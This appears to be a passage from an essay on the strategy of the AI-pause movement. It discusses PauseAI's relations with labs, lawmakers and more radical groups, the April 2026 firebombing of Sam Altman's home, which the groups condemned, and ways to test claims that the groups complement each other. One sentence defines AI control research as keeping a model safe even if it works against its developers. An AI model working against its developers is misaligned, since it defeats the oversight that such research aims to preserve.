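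This argument is most likely to move people who are already worried. Suppose 50 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are worried and 30 of them resign. The campaign gains 30 credible witnesses, but the lab loses three-fifths of the people who might have turned an outside demand into practice. Kokotajlo's career since he left OpenAI suggests that the gain can be large. Still, pressure to resign supports the first of the four claims at the expense of the second. Staff could instead stay until the company crosses a line they have named in advance, and then leave together. That would only work if they still recognised the line after years of friendship with colleagues and growing shareholdings, and Moyer's warning about reformers applies to them. Publishing a signed statement of the line would make it harder to forget.

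Moyer also anticipated the problem with modest laws. In his 1987 text he lists minor reforms among the ways the powerful get through a crisis, and he advises movements not to compromise "too much too soon". In October 2026 protesters asked Congress for both a freeze and more thoughtful regulation, as KQED reported, so a senator could support only the regulation and claim to have listened. Fournes thinks a single precise demand protects a movement from this, because its supporters would notice if they were given something else. Illinois built a stricter law on California's, but moving from a modest law to a stricter one depends on voters staying interested after the first law passes, and on Congress leaving the states free to go further.

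PauseAI reports one case in which campaigners may have pushed a copied rule further. It says its February conference at the European Parliament led Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the AI Act through the Parliament, to suggest adding conditional limits on development above certain capability levels to the EU's code of practice. But Benifei had worked on the subject for years and may already have had the idea.

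Public concern fits best with laws and treaties, since a politician risks less by signing what voters want, but it may not be necessary. Charbel-Raphael pointed out that the US government had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without visible public demand. Fournes conceded the point but replied that another executive could undo an overnight ban just as quickly. He and da Rui also acknowledge that governments reached a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency for it, but argue that the incentives to continue are much stronger for AI.

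The suggested orders do not fit together easily. Building a lead first means pausing late. Copying company practice into law works best early, before competition leads companies to weaken their practices. Da Rui and Fournes think a movement has to exist before the crisis that gives it its chance, so in their view campaigners can't wait for either. One schedule might suit everyone, with organising, modest laws and inspection methods now and a pause when the lead is longest or the evidence most alarming. But nobody has the authority to tell campaigners when to hold back, as this schedule would require.

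### Staying in touch while looking separate

A radical flank is likely to help moderates only if people can tell the two apart. That may be difficult, because a division of labour requires the groups to talk to each other, and they often share the funders that Leicht worries about.

An attack in April 2026 showed how hard it is to stay separate. According to federal charges, a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home early on 10 April and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and objected to commentators calling the suspect a "PauseAI activist". He had joined its public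 chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that none contained an explicit call to violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

The Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack that day, in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Five days later, Goldman (2026) explained in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that these were two groups with similar names and that both denied the suspect had ever been a member. Reporters who checked could tell the groups apart, but someone who wanted to blame AI critics in general had no reason to check. A movement that lets anyone join its chat server will always risk being blamed in this way.

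PauseAI refuses to ally with anyone it expects to foster violence, and promises to break publicly with any group that advocates violence. After the alleged threat by a Stop AI member in 2025, PauseAI US said that its volunteers must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. A group that refuses an alliance can still benefit from the contrast with the rebels, but that help is accidental, and the rebels are not its partners in any division of labour.

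PauseAI has a similar problem with PauseAI US, a separate organisation. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's essay told them that each group will get credit and blame for what the other does, whatever the disclaimers, unless one changes its name. Another complained that the head of PauseAI US had repeatedly attacked him and others personally online, in his case partly for attending a conference with Anthropic employees. He said he would not give money to either group while they shared a name. A third thought it was probably useful to have someone confront people at the labs. The last two reactions both make sense, because confronting insiders makes a group a radical flank but also makes insiders refuse to work with it.

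Respected figures sometimes do the distancing themselves. Fournes says that Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, keeps some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect his middle-ground position. This means PauseAI loses an endorsement, but officials still find Bengio easier to listen to.

PauseAI tries to stay nonpartisan, while some broader coalitions make the opposite choice. The partners listed for Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the October protest, include a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Schools Drop ICE. These partners bring in more people but link the demand to one side of American politics.

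Open cooperation seems easiest between groups that want nearly the same thing. PauseAI's German chapter works closely with ControlAI, and the two attended an event at the Bundestag together. In Washington, a MIRI employee attending in a personal capacity explained the dangers of AI to a congressional office while PauseAI US's organising director covered policy. In both cases, neither partner needs to look more moderate than the other. Groups that do need to look different can help each other with little contact. Charbel-Raphael credits PauseAI France with publicly challenging well-known French sceptics of AI risk, which would have been difficult for an organisation like CeSIA. CeSIA could benefit from this without planning it.

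Distance may also affect how well each side reasons. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris argues that moderates reason better because they have to persuade company staff, who know the subject well, while radicals mostly address people who don't. If so, radicals have the most to gain from contact. A PauseAI volunteer who had worked in machine learning partly agreed. He wants two-way conversation with lab staff but struggles to get it, and he accepts this as a consequence of campaigning.

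Other readers who discussed the essay on LessWrong were less convinced. Yudkowsky argued that people are called moderates because they hold agreeable beliefs, and gave the example of a 2020 forecast that put advanced AI around 2050. Another reader thought physicists would have the same advantages to an even greater degree, because the advantages come from working on easier questions. When someone asked what moderates had persuaded companies to do, one commenter named research on AI control, which aims to keep a model safe even if it works against its developers, and companies' plans to adopt some of it.

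The volunteer described radical and moderate work as a "pincer movement", in which radicals prepare an audience for the moderates' arguments. The experiments on radical demands found no such effect on support for a moderate group. A pincer movement also needs a shared target, but Shlegeris wants companies to adopt cheap safeguards, while PauseAI US wants them to stop. The volunteer said the pincer idea was not why he campaigned, but it made him less worried about doing harm if he turned out to be on the wrong side. That is closer to an argument for backups.

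### What would make a group withdraw the claim

Da Rui and Fournes's essay was a fundraising appeal, where it is convenient to say that groups complement one another. PauseAI had funds only until October 2026, and they asked for $300,000 a year for it to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, or about $3.5 million to go further. They wrote that PauseAI and the rest of the field could not replace each other's work. This claim spares donors from choosing between groups and groups from criticising one another. Some of the evidence is also generous to PauseAI. They report that people who joined the February march in London because of present-day harms came to agree on a pause "of their own accord" at a closing assembly. Someone who was there did not remember this happening and said that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march.

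The claim may still be true, but a group that makes it should be able to name a result that would change its mind. PauseAI has partly done this. It lists taking money from better work among its possible failures and admits that this is hard to observe. It says it will watch whether its donations come from the same pool as that work's and whether advisers it trusts point to a better use. If so, it says it could scale back, hand work to others or merge. By watching for these signs, PauseAI could learn whether it diverts resources, but it would learn little about its effect on insiders. To test that, it could compare legislators' willingness to sign before and after a chapter starts campaigning in their country. If legislators briefed by ControlAI become less willing, relative to legislators elsewhere, PauseAI should stop claiming that it helps.

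Safety staff at a lab could keep a dated list of the measures they propose and what each would cost. If after a few years the company has adopted only the free ones, even when outsiders were pressing for more, the staff are not turning outside demands into practice. Supporters of voluntary commitments should reconsider if legislators drop a strict bill because of the White House Accord.

Advocates of a national lead need to say in advance how long the lead must be. If the American lead reaches the 24 months McGuire hoped for and either Washington still offers no restraint or Beijing still won't discuss limits, their argument has failed. Without a number, they can always reply that the lead was not yet long enough.

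When one group claims to help another, the second group is better placed to judge, because the claim is about its work. Charbel-Raphael wrote that losing PauseAI would be a loss to the field, and he wondered why people who agree with a pause seem reluctant to be associated with the group. The commenter who had been to the conference with Anthropic's staff would presumably give a less favourable account. Before reading an application, a funder could privately ask people like these whether the applicant helps their work, since it is awkward to criticise another group in the field on a public forum.
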